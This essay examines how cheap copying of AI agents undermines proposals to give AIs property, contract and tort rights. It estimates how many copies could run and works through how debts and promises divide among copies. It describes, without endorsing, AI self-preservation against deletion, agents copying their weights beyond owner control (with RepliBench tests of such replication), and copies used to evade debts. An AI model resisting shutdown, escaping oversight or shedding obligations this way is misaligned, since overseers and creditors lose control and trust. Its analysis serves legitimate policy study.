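# Rapid copying of AI agents as a problem for rights-based coexistence

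## Copies of AI agents and the proposal to give AIs private-law rights

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Some legal scholars and philosophers expect agents to become capable enough that their goals could bring them into conflict with people. To reduce that danger, they propose giving AIs private-law rights, the rights to hold property, make enforceable contracts and sue for harm. Humans and AIs would then coexist much as people and companies do now, trading with one another and taking disputes to court.

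Property, contracts and lawsuits developed among humans, who are usually born one at a time and take years to reach the age at which they can make binding contracts. An operator can duplicate an AI agent about as fast as a computer can load it. How serious a problem this difference is for the coexistence proposal depends partly on what a copy is.

### What an operator copies

Developers train an AI model by running a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The trained weights are stored in a file. Training can take months and a great deal of money, but copying the file copies the model and takes little more than storage space.

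The file does nothing until a computer loads and runs it. Each running process is called an instance and has its own context, the material it is currently working from (its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its searches). It may also have a memory, made up of notes that it saved in earlier sessions and can consult again. Two people who use the same chatbot at the same time are normally talking to two instances. These have identical weights but separate contexts, so neither is working from the other's conversation.

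A copy of an agent is a new instance that starts with the same weights as an existing agent. How closely it resembles the original depends on what else the operator gives it. Suppose an agent has spent a month negotiating office leases for a client. A new instance given only the weights has the same skills and tendencies but no record of the client. If the operator adds the agent's instructions, the new instance starts the same job over with the same goal, and may reopen points that the landlords thought were settled. If the operator copies the agent's full history, including its context and memory, the new instance starts with a record of every offer and promise the original made, and that record may not show which of the two came first. The two then diverge as they receive different messages. All agents copied, directly or indirectly, from one original form a copy family, whether or not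 they still agree.

Human reproduction is slow by comparison. A pregnancy lasts about nine months and usually produces one child, who in most countries waits some eighteen years for full legal capacity. Adults spend money and time raising the child, who inherits a mixture of two parents' genes but none of their memories, and whose aims the parents can influence but not set. A copied agent needs no upbringing. It can start work at once with the original's skills and, if the operator wishes, the original's goal. It does need hardware and electricity for as long as it runs, and their cost is the main physical constraint on the number of copies.

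### Trade in place of conflict

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a Virginia Law Review article by a law professor and a philosopher, sets out the coexistence proposal in detail. It considers AIs that have moderate power, can reason about what others will do, and have goals that conflict at least partly with human goals. People can reliably control a weaker system, while a much stronger one could overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Law could make a difference across the wide range between those extremes. Salib and Goldstein place systems of roughly human ability in that range, and point out that even an AI less intelligent than people can "instantly clone itself" and work around the clock.

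Salib and Goldstein trace the danger to ownership. A company that owns an AI may modify or delete it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by forty per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by eighty, the company has a commercial reason to switch. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist, because deletion would stop it from pursuing its goals. Resistance gives the company, and the government behind it, a stronger reason to shut the AI down. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

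They argue that threats of punishment do not help here, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. They also have little faith in a bare right not to be switched off. Such a right would benefit the AI roughly as much as it harmed people, so people would have a continuing motive to break the promise, and the AI would have little reason to trust it.

Contracts are different because both parties gain. People might, for example, supply computing power that an AI can use for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace would come from a very large number of ordinary bargains like this, rather than from a peace treaty enforced by a court, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Each bargain creates a little wealth, and a war would cut off all the later ones, so a party that expects decades of profitable trade would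 lose more by attacking than it could seize. They compare this with the way economic interdependence makes war between countries less likely.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a shorter statement of the argument, Salib and Goldstein (2024) explain that the right to contract would be worthless to an AI that could not keep what it earned, so their proposal includes property rights. It also includes the right to bring basic tort claims, which are private suits over wrongs such as injury or damage to property. Without that right, a counterparty could use threats to get what it would otherwise have to buy. The proposal leaves out votes and other political rights as probably superfluous to its purpose. An AI with property would have something to lose, so the law could then impose duties on it, such as a ban on buying weapons, and enforce them with effective penalties.

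The proposal assumes that people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than others, even when one is worse at it. An AI that is better than people at everything may still pay them to do less valuable tasks if its own time is worth more elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on AI time staying scarce, and cheap copying could make it less so.

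Corporations are the model because they already have these rights, although they are not human and their goals can diverge from everyone else's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, traces modern corporate personhood to the Dutch East India Company, which from 1602 could own property, make contracts and sue or be sued as an entity. Personhood in this sense means only the capacity to bear legal rights and duties, which can differ between kinds of legal person. As the essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, corporations can own property and be held liable for harms but cannot vote.

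One weakness of the comparison with corporations is that a fine deters a corporation because people inside it fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, whereas an AI agent on its own has no such people inside it. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) partly answers this by arguing that an agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by cutting off either. The commentary concedes that it is still unclear whether real systems would respond to such incentives.

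Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. They define the AIs that concern them by what they can do, and their model covers only goal-directed behaviour. A system that reliably acts to obtain computing power should respond to prices and penalties whether or not it feels anything.

### Welfare and freedom as grounds for rights

An older argument for AI rights starts from the AIs' own interests. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if things can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. Many animals qualify because they feel pain, and some researchers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think that AIs might come to qualify too. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience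 within a decade. Rights based on an AI's interests resemble laws against cruelty to animals, in that they protect the holder from the worst treatment but need not let it earn or own anything.

Salib and Goldstein urge even people who care about AI welfare to argue for AI rights on the grounds of human safety. They contend that questions about machine consciousness may be intractable and that voters are more likely to accept rights that protect people. They also argue that freedom to trade would serve an AI's interests better than a list of protections written by humans, who can only guess what those interests are.

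The two grounds have different implications for copies. If running instances can suffer, each presumably has its own claim, however alike they are. On the safety ground, the number of decision-makers matters more than the number of instances. Salib and Goldstein remark in a footnote that millions of copies with identical goals would best be described as a single actor if they could coordinate, and they leave open how to tell one AI from another.

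Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) makes a broader case, also on practical grounds, for bringing AIs into the legal system with many of the rights that adult humans have, including ownership of themselves. Barnett expects the first agents with independent goals to be too weak to seize power, and to seek autonomy instead by copying their weights to computers outside their owner's control or by asking for legal freedom. He argues that refusing them that freedom would give them every reason to hide what they want. His argument is separate from the case for AI welfare, which he also thinks has merit, and he would combine legal freedom with technical controls. He thinks the policy would have little downside if AIs share human goals, since such AIs could give their income away.

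In the discussion below Barnett's essay, Steven Byrnes objected that making something illegal does not stop agents from wanting it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make more if it may own property, but it might make still more by secretly starting a pandemic that left it with its trading partners' assets. Barnett answered that people with very different preferences mostly live in peace because their institutions reward cooperation, and that for a paperclip-maker of roughly human ability, the risk of being deactivated would outweigh the gains from crime. Byrnes attributed much of that peace instead to a strong human desire to fit in, which AIs may not share.

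Byrnes is right that granting rights does not remove the need for enforcement, and Barnett does not claim that every agent would cooperate. They disagree largely about how likely an AI is to get caught and how much it would then lose. Copying can reduce that loss, because deactivation, a grave threat to an agent that exists once, is a much smaller threat if other members of the agent's copy family will go on pursuing its goal.

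### The law at the end of 2026

For now, AIs hold no rights in the United States. Companies own them as they own other software, though according to AI Frontiers, courts and legislatures have not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else. People and firms remain responsible for the harm AIs cause. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own.

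By September 2026, four states had gone further and barred AI legal personhood outright, by AI Frontiers' count: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and then Tennessee, whose legislature passed its bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) still put the number at "at least four" in December. Legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states, often with near-identical wording. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2, and by late April the bill had also received a "do pass" report, according to JD Supra. It seems not to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules. Ohio has a bill pending, but Trau's *Ohio likely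 won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state would probably pass no AI legislation this year. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced another proposed ban, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Sponsors of the bans on AI personhood give religious reasons, or want to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software. The bans have little immediate effect, because AIs had no rights to lose. They mainly prevent judges from recognising an AI as a person later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June.

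Two governments have moved the other way, both through company law. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run, with human shareholders optional. Even the most autonomous form needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the Secretary of State and the head of a firm that sells AI compliance software have proposed a new legal entity for agents. Their *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) calls for a supervised trial first. Officials could suspend an entity or ask a court to dissolve it, banking would be prohibited, and the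 scheme would expire after 30 months, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Markovic reports that by December a draft Delaware bill to let AI agents manage companies had cleared a legislative subcommittee.

The state bans would not necessarily block such schemes. The statutes deny legal personhood only to the AI itself, and an ordinary company run by software is already a legal person. If AIs exercise private-law rights in the next few years, they will more likely do so through a company than as legal persons themselves.

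### The assumption about numbers

One owner can already register dozens of companies cheaply in a week. The law has coped, partly because companies get no vote or other equal share of anything, and partly because each has so far needed people to run it. AI agents would remove that need. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank lists creation "at almost no cost" first among the features that distinguish AI entities from ordinary firms, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI Frontiers warns that a single company could produce very large numbers of digital persons.

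People can accumulate property, but they cannot turn themselves into a thousand adult claimants within a week, so no rule of property, contract or inheritance has had to provide for it. The law of persons assumes that the number of rights-holders changes slowly and that no single rights-holder can decide it. Both assumptions fail once an AI agent holds rights and can make copies that hold them too.

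## How many copies can run, and who has reason to make them

AI agents run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A company that holds a thousand duplicates of a model's file but has chips for only ten instances can run ten. At any moment, therefore,

copies running = available computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs.

Buying more chips lets more copies run. The number of copies can also grow without new hardware, because more efficient models and software reduce the computing power each copy needs.

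### What one copy needs

*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian chip-research centre imec, tested models on coding tasks using hardware of several sizes. The weights of Kimi K3, a large downloadable model, take up 1.4 terabytes, which left too little working memory on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. On a server with eight chips that had more memory, K3 handled 16 coding sessions at once. GLM-5.2, a rival model, handled 24 on the B200 server. Running even one copy of K3 therefore takes a whole server, but that server can run 15 more copies without extra chips.

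Copies can share a machine this way because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and one reading can serve every session in progress. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out the effect for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If B sessions each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the rack needs roughly

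max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds.

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights, which takes the same time however many sessions there are. Each session adds half a millisecond for reading its own stored context. The 1.5B term is calculation time, which becomes the limit beyond about 869 sessions. A single session takes about 0.87 seconds and 869 simultaneous sessions take about 1.3, so each extra copy adds very little time. Real racks are slower than the formula suggests, and Epoch AI cut its theoretical output estimate by more than a third after checking it against measured runs.

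Long contexts use up this advantage. When each session reads 25,000 tokens, calculation becomes the limit at about 130 sessions. An agent copied with a month of its history in context therefore uses more of the machine's capacity than one copied with its weights alone.

### How many copies the hardware could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the company could run about 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation starts from an estimated output of 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, eight hours of thinking comes to about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output equalled the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and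 a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and by that measure the same output matched only 2.4 to 24 million workers. An older method, which divides computing power by the amount a human brain is thought to use, gives about 100,000. All these figures cover only work that AI could already do.

The May 2026 study of the compute crunch covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Running Kimi K2.6, these chips could generate about 6 billion tokens a second in sessions with 25,000 tokens of input, or 500 million in sessions with 128,000. Epoch AI uses these two lengths to represent agents. The study assumes that each session must receive at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing by 35 gives a maximum of about 170 million agents with the shorter input, or 14 million with the longer.

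Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, look further ahead. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits chip production, to estimate the number of top-end chips for 2025 to 2027, then multiply by the number of sessions each chip can run. The result, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million copies of the most capable models running at once. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these copies would supply the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

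The projection counts chips that data centres have not yet installed, and Li and Bye warn that construction could delay their installation. It also treats all the hardware as available for agents, although developers need much of it to train new models. The estimates differ so widely mainly because nobody agrees on how much hardware one copy needs. But even the low central estimates are in the millions if the comparison with brains is excluded.

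### Copies that pay for more copies

A working copy can earn money, and its owner can spend the money on hardware for another. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware for one copy costs $20,000 and that the copy earns $40,000 a year above its running cost, which is mainly electricity and upkeep. After six months it has paid for a second copy. If every copy keeps reinvesting, one copy becomes four after a year, 1,024 after five years and about a million after ten. The number of copies doubles in the time one copy takes to pay for another, which is the hardware cost divided by the yearly surplus.

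A surplus of that size is conceivable while human wages still set the market price. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for the same task.

Even at this pace, a copy family that starts with one agent needs 25 doublings, or twelve and a half years, to reach 33 million. A company that already owns large data centres can load the same weights onto all its chips at once, so how fast it can make copies depends on how many chips it has. Self-financing therefore matters most for agents that start with little.

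Chip supply would also limit copy families that tried to grow at the same time. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, which increased 2.6 times according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If every family quadrupled each year, as in the example, together they would use up nearly all the growth in agent capacity.

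Competition for chips would then raise their price. Chip makers are expanding, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more after TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, announced spending of up to $56 billion for the year. If scarcity doubled the hardware cost in the example to $40,000, the payback time would also double, to a year.

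Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons why growth might slow before 2030. The blog Strange Loop Canon estimated that the electricity supply would limit the number of agents worldwide to about 40 million in 2030. The estimate assumes that each agent uses a whole chip of an older type. Several sessions can share a chip, so the true limit is probably higher.

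Earnings may also fall as copies compete with one another for work. If the surplus in the example drops to $10,000 a year, the payback time is two years. If the hardware wears out after four years, a copy needs a surplus of $5,000 a year just to replace it.

Epoch AI's researchers have raised the possibility of both a shortage and a glut of computing capacity. In May they found demand for tokens growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. In October, Li and Bye calculated that if just a fifth of the hardware on its way served paying customers, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. Either a shortage or a glut would slow self-financed growth, because a shortage raises the price of hardware and a glut reduces what copies earn.

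Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider where such growth could lead over a longer period. They write about machine minds that may be conscious, but their account of reproduction applies to any software that earns enough to cover its costs. Producers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it, and each new machine can hold a fully capable mind from its first day. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen within part of one lifetime. A human population growing at one per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, so twenty doublings take about 1,400 years. The copies in the example double twenty times in ten years. If hardware also keeps getting cheaper, each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth continues until something else, such as natural resources, runs short.

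Shulman and Bostrom also expect rapid turnover. An operator can delete one digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the latest version. Competition gives the operator a reason to do so whenever the newer version earns more on the same hardware. This could happen often, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though cheaper chips may account for some of the fall. Such turnover could produce enormous numbers of mature minds that are able to run indefinitely but usually last a short time. If they have interests of their own, Shulman and Bostrom argue, dying so early might give them an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

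Turnover also affects the coexistence proposal. In Salib and Goldstein's argument, an agent resists its owner because it expects the owner to replace it with a better one. Frequent new versions would make that expectation reasonable for almost every agent. Turnover would also make a count of the agents running today miss most of those that had run during the year. If a million agents ran at a time and all were replaced every three months, four million would run in a year.

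### Developers, users and agents as makers of copies

Developers hold the weights of their own models and have access to large amounts of hardware, and they run copies to earn revenue and speed up research. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking fifty times as fast as a human. Developers also have reasons to limit the number of copies. A chip running an agent can't be used to train the next model at the same time, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 44 per cent of its computing power to run models in 2025. Adding more copies may also bring diminishing returns. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress could stall even with millions of virtual researchers if nobody can divide up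 their work and combine the results.

Users make a copy whenever they start a new session, usually without thinking of it as copying. People who download a model can also run it on their own servers, where its developer cannot count the copies.

In commercial use, one request now often starts several agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026) reports that long, many-step agent tasks have come to dominate traffic on commercial AI services since November 2025. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* draws on real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a main agent passes parts of a job to subagents. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can direct up to 100 subagents, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026). That paper opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder accepts an offer to improve a slow internet connection.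 The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and these bring in other companies' models, which are not copies in the sense used here.

In a swarm, the user sets the task and the agent decides how many instances to start, so it is not obvious whether the user or the agent made the copies. The householder, for example, did not choose to run seventeen instances. If the instances run on the developer's own servers, the developer can still cap their number or shut them down.

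An agent that copied itself without anyone's permission would need its own weights, hardware to run them on and a way to keep paying for that hardware. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tested these abilities separately in controlled settings. The strongest models could do many of the component tasks, such as obtaining computing power from a cloud provider, but had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones can probably do more. Unless the law limited copying, private-law rights would remove some of the remaining obstacles by letting an agent lawfully earn money and rent hardware.

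### Whether an agent would want copies

A common view in AI safety is that a capable agent will seek whatever helps it reach its goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) applies this view to self-improvement, arguing that AIs that can make themselves smarter probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Copies seem useful for almost any goal too, since a hundred agents can usually get more done than one.

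Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes this reasoning. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. An AI that builds a smarter successor would face the same danger as people who build a smarter AI, because the successor may have different goals and be powerful enough to harm its creator in pursuing them. Training the successor on the same task would not rule this out, since training does not reliably produce the intended goal. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Salib concludes that AIs of roughly human ability would put off improving themselves until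 they could be sure of a successor's goals. In a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he adds that an AI that modified itself would run the same risk, because the changed version would want to keep its new goals.

Exact copying may not avoid the problem, even though the copy has the same weights and so the same learned goals. The main reason is that two agents with identical goals can still be rivals if each one's goal refers to itself. Another reason, which Salib gives, is that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, as corporations and governments do.

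Suppose an agent has enough steel for 1,000 paper clips and makes a copy that takes half of it. If the agent wants there to be as many clips as possible, it loses nothing, because the copy's clips count in full, and the two may finish sooner. If its goal is indexed to itself, meaning that it wants to make as many clips as possible itself, the copy's clips don't count and it makes 500 instead of 1,000. The copy inherits this goal with itself as the subject, so it would do better if it also took the original's share.

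Salib expects indexed goals to be the norm. Training has to reward a system for its own actions, because rewarding it for every paper clip made anywhere in the world would teach it nothing. He infers that the system will probably learn goals that refer to itself too.

This inference is weak. When an agent trains alone, the clip gets made only if that agent makes it, so the reward fits the goals "the clip gets made" and "I make the clip" equally well. Salib stresses that many goals can fit the same rewards, and he gives no strong reason why training should produce the self-referring one. Rewarding a swarm for finishing a job, whichever instance did the work, would instead favour a goal that any copy can fulfil.

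Even if an agent's goal is indexed to itself, the agent may identify with its own running process, its weights, or its whole family of copies. Developers typically run many instances of a model during training and use the results to update one set of weights, so training does not clearly favour identifying with a single process. An agent that identified with its weights would treat a copy's success as its own.

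An agent with a strictly indexed goal might still make copies if it could control them, just as self-interested people hire staff. In the earlier example, a copy that gave the original half its $40,000 surplus would cover the cost of its hardware in a year and bring in a profit after that. But the copy would have the same kind of goal and would rather keep the money, so the arrangement depends on whether the original can enforce it. An agent can also limit the risk by making copies that last for only one task, as subagents often do.

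Salib's argument about the danger of being overpowered applies less to copies than to improved successors. A smarter successor might destroy its creator at little risk to itself, but an exact copy starts out no stronger than the original. An AI that accepted the argument might therefore copy itself instead of improving itself, particularly if any copy could fulfil its goal.

An AI with a strictly indexed goal could use extra chips to run faster. Salib regards faster hardware as a relatively low-risk form of self-improvement. However, he thinks a very fast version might develop new goals, and that an AI would need conspicuous projects, such as building a chip factory, to become that fast. Renting existing chips would attract less attention. Shulman and Bostrom expect the number of chips needed to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first. Agents that refuse to copy themselves may therefore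 compete with self-copying agents for the same hardware.

If 99 out of 100 agents refuse to copy themselves and the remaining one doubles every six months, it and its copies will outnumber the others after three and a half years. Salib argues that AIs that feared self-improvement could jointly resist an arms race, because software agents may cooperate more easily than people. But an agent whose goal any copy could fulfil would have little reason to join a similar pact against copying. A pact among agents also would not stop developers and users from starting new instances, whether or not the agent would choose to be copied.

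## Property and contracts after an agent is copied

Once an agent with private-law rights is copied, the law has to decide what the agent and each copy own and owe. Courts already divide estates in inheritance and divorce, but in those cases they usually know who earned the money and signed the contracts, whereas an agent and its copies all remember doing both.

Suppose an agent has $90,000 in the bank and owes a lender $30,000. It has also promised a shipping company that it will negotiate freight rates exclusively for that company for two years. It then makes two copies of itself, each with its full memory. Three agents, A, B and C, now remember earning the money, taking out the loan and making the promise. All three know the bank password and the shipping company's confidential prices. A is the process that was already running, but others can verify this only if someone kept a record.

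Four rules could settle who has what:

| Rule | The $90,000 | The $30,000 debt | The exclusive promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | A owns it and may give it away | A owes it | Binds A |
| Copies start with nothing | A owns it but may not give B or C any | A owes it | Binds A |
| Equal division | $30,000 each | $10,000 each | Has no natural division |
| Joint ownership | All three own it together | Each is liable for all of it | Binds all three |

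### If the original keeps everything

In an early essay on uploads (software copies of human minds), the economist Robin Hanson assumes for simplicity that the original keeps its possessions, spouse and job while the copy starts from scratch (*If Uploads Come First*, 1994).

Under this rule, the lender has the same debtor with the same money as before, but A can still avoid repayment by giving the $90,000 to B and then claiming to be unable to pay. Courts can already undo gifts that a debtor makes to cheat creditors. They would find it harder to challenge a payment to B for "research", and B could pass the money on to its own copies. Arbel and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre with twins who are both content as long as either one prospers, where one twin gives all her assets to the other so that nobody can seize them. A human debtor who tries this has to trust the recipient to return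 the money, but an agent whose goal any copy can fulfil loses nothing even if B keeps it.

Assets are harder to recover when an agent's copies operate across borders. A passage quoted in *Human Indignity* (2018) imagines copies of a software-run company in three jurisdictions, each a legal person. If a court seized the assets of one, the others would not be affected, and in some places setting up a new company takes an hour and costs $70.

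The client does worse than the lender. A is still bound, but B and C never promised anything and could immediately start negotiating for the client's competitors. Trade-secret law might stop them from revealing the client's prices, but not from using the same skill against the client. The client could have made the agent promise not to copy itself, but then only A would owe damages for breaking it.

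This rule therefore rewards an agent that wants to escape a promise. For an agent that wants wealth for itself, the appeal of copying itself depends on which of the three it expects to be. If it expects to be A, it keeps its $60,000 and gains two competitors. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it has a one-in-three chance of $60,000 and a two-in-three chance of nothing.

### Whether there is an original

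Suppose the operator pauses the agent, saves its state to a file and loads the file on three machines. None of the three is the process that was running before. Even an uninterrupted process is hard for the law to identify because, as Arbel and colleagues note, a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. The bank can't use the password to decide which agent holds the account, since all three have it.

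Philosophers call the division of one person into two fission. Derek Parfit considered a case in which both resulting people have the original's memories and intentions. They cannot both be the original, because they would then be the same person as each other, and they are plainly two people. Nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that each might still have everything that matters in ordinary survival, so what matters cannot be identity. On this view, there is no useful answer for a court that asks which copy is really the borrower.

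David Lewis tried to preserve the link between survival and identity. The course notes *17 Survival and Identity* explain his view that two people existed all along and shared every stage of their lives until the split, as two bus routes can share a street before they diverge. His postscript, *Survival PS*, adds that a desire formed during the shared stage belongs to both people, even if one dies soon after the split. By the same reasoning, A, B and C all took out the loan and made the promise.

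A lender can't use Lewis's count directly, because the number of borrowers who signed in January would depend on whether anyone made copies in June. The lender can avoid this by distinguishing identity from identity at a time, and counting one borrower at signing and three after the copying. But neither philosopher offers a reason to single out one copy as the owner. If a rule needs an original, the law has to designate one, for example by requiring the agent to name the future account holder before it copies itself.

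Public opinion is no clearer. The psychologist John Protzko and his colleagues asked people about debtors who had died but whose brains had been transplanted into new bodies. *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) reports that about a third thought the obligations stayed with the body, about a third thought they followed the mind, and the rest split them between the two. Accountants, lawyers and bankers were more likely than other people to choose the body. Software has no body, and the nearest equivalent is the server it runs on, which often belongs to someone else.

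The difficulty is that a copied agent has several successors. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* discusses a simpler case, in which a single emulation replaces a dying person. If the law treats the two as the same person, the emulation takes over all of the person's rights, wealth and debts.

### Starting with nothing, dividing and sharing

A stricter version of the rule that the original keeps everything would bar A from giving B or C any money. This would prevent the simplest way of cheating the lender, but it would not protect the client any better. B and C also need hardware immediately and cannot pay for it. Hanson argues that a copy might accept starting life in debt if it expected to earn enough to repay the loan and still meet its minimum needs.

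A itself could lend B the money for its hardware. At the earnings assumed earlier, B could repay the loan in six months, but it might have to promise A half its earnings for years if it had no other way to keep running. A rule that seems to deter copying can therefore make it profitable for the maker, because the copies bear the cost. The rule also fails if none of the three counts as the original, because all three would then be copies with nothing, the $90,000 would have no owner and the lender would have no debtor.

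Equal division makes it unnecessary to identify the original. Sandberg (1997) suggested it for uploads in the mailing-list post *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, but would let them agree on a different division in advance or pool their property. Social contracts such as marriage would be open to renegotiation. In the freight case, each agent would hold $30,000 and owe $10,000, for a net worth of $20,000.

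The lender now has three debtors, each owing $10,000. Suppose each agent stakes its $30,000 on a separate venture that has an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. Each failure costs the lender $10,000, so its expected loss is $15,000. If each agent were liable for the whole debt, one success would produce $60,000, more than enough to repay the loan. The lender would lose the full $30,000 only if all three ventures failed, a one-in-eight chance, so its expected loss would be $3,750.

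The exclusive promise is harder to divide. If it binds only one agent, the client faces the same two competitors as before. If it binds all three, B and C must turn down other freight work even though the client may need only one negotiator. If the parties renegotiated, as Sandberg proposes for marriage, the client could hire all three or release two of them for a fee.

Equal division discourages copying by an agent that wants wealth for itself, since 60 agents would have only $1,000 each. This would not deter an agent that cares about the family's total wealth. The rule also creates a new kind of theft, because someone who stole the agent's files and ran nine copies could claim nine tenths of its bank balance, or $81,000. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of emulated minds, lists lost investments among the reasons most such minds would fear theft. A copy's share would have to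 depend on proof that the agent had agreed to the copying.

Under joint ownership, copying cannot dilute the lender's claim or free anyone from the promise to the client. Hanson suggests that lenders might lend to a whole copy family, or refuse to lend to any agent whose relative had deliberately defaulted. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman (2023) suggest more generally that related instances might have collective rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or a shared reputation. They reason that the law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, although they may have changed a great deal since, and that two fresh copies can be more alike than the same person at twenty and at sixty.

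Copies of an agent can try to spend the same money on the same day, unlike a person at twenty and the same person at sixty. If copies A, B and C each see $90,000 in the account, set aside $30,000 for the loan and commit the rest, they will have promised $180,000 with only $60,000 to spend. In the podcast interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the host, Daniel Filan, similarly objects that a bank account shared by his whole family, from which his sister could also withdraw, would be much less useful to him than his own. Salib replies that the law used to treat the household, controlled by the father, as the owner of property, and that what counts as the owner should depend on cost and practicality. They agree that shared rights make more sense for agents that have similar preferences and can communicate.

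Copies meet both conditions at first, and a common ledger could stop them from spending the same dollar twice. After five years in different jobs, the copies may have little in common, yet under joint liability B would still be liable for C's latest failed venture. A cautious agent would therefore be slow to copy itself. In a family of copies that stays united, joint liability may instead encourage copying, because more earners are liable for each loan and the cheaper credit can pay for more copies.

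A combination of rules would probably work best. Before copying itself, the agent would state who is to get the $90,000. All three agents would remain liable for the whole of the old loan and bound by the old promise, so that copying would not free any of them from an existing obligation. Each would be solely responsible for debts it took on later, so that none would pay for another's mistakes. The client would gain somewhat, because three agents instead of one would be barred from working for its competitors, but the agent could avoid this by paying the client to release it from the promise before making copies.

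This solution depends on a reliable record of when the agent was copied and what it had already signed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can now create lasting copies without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a registered company owned by humans and run by AIs, which could supply such a record.

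### Skill that every copy has

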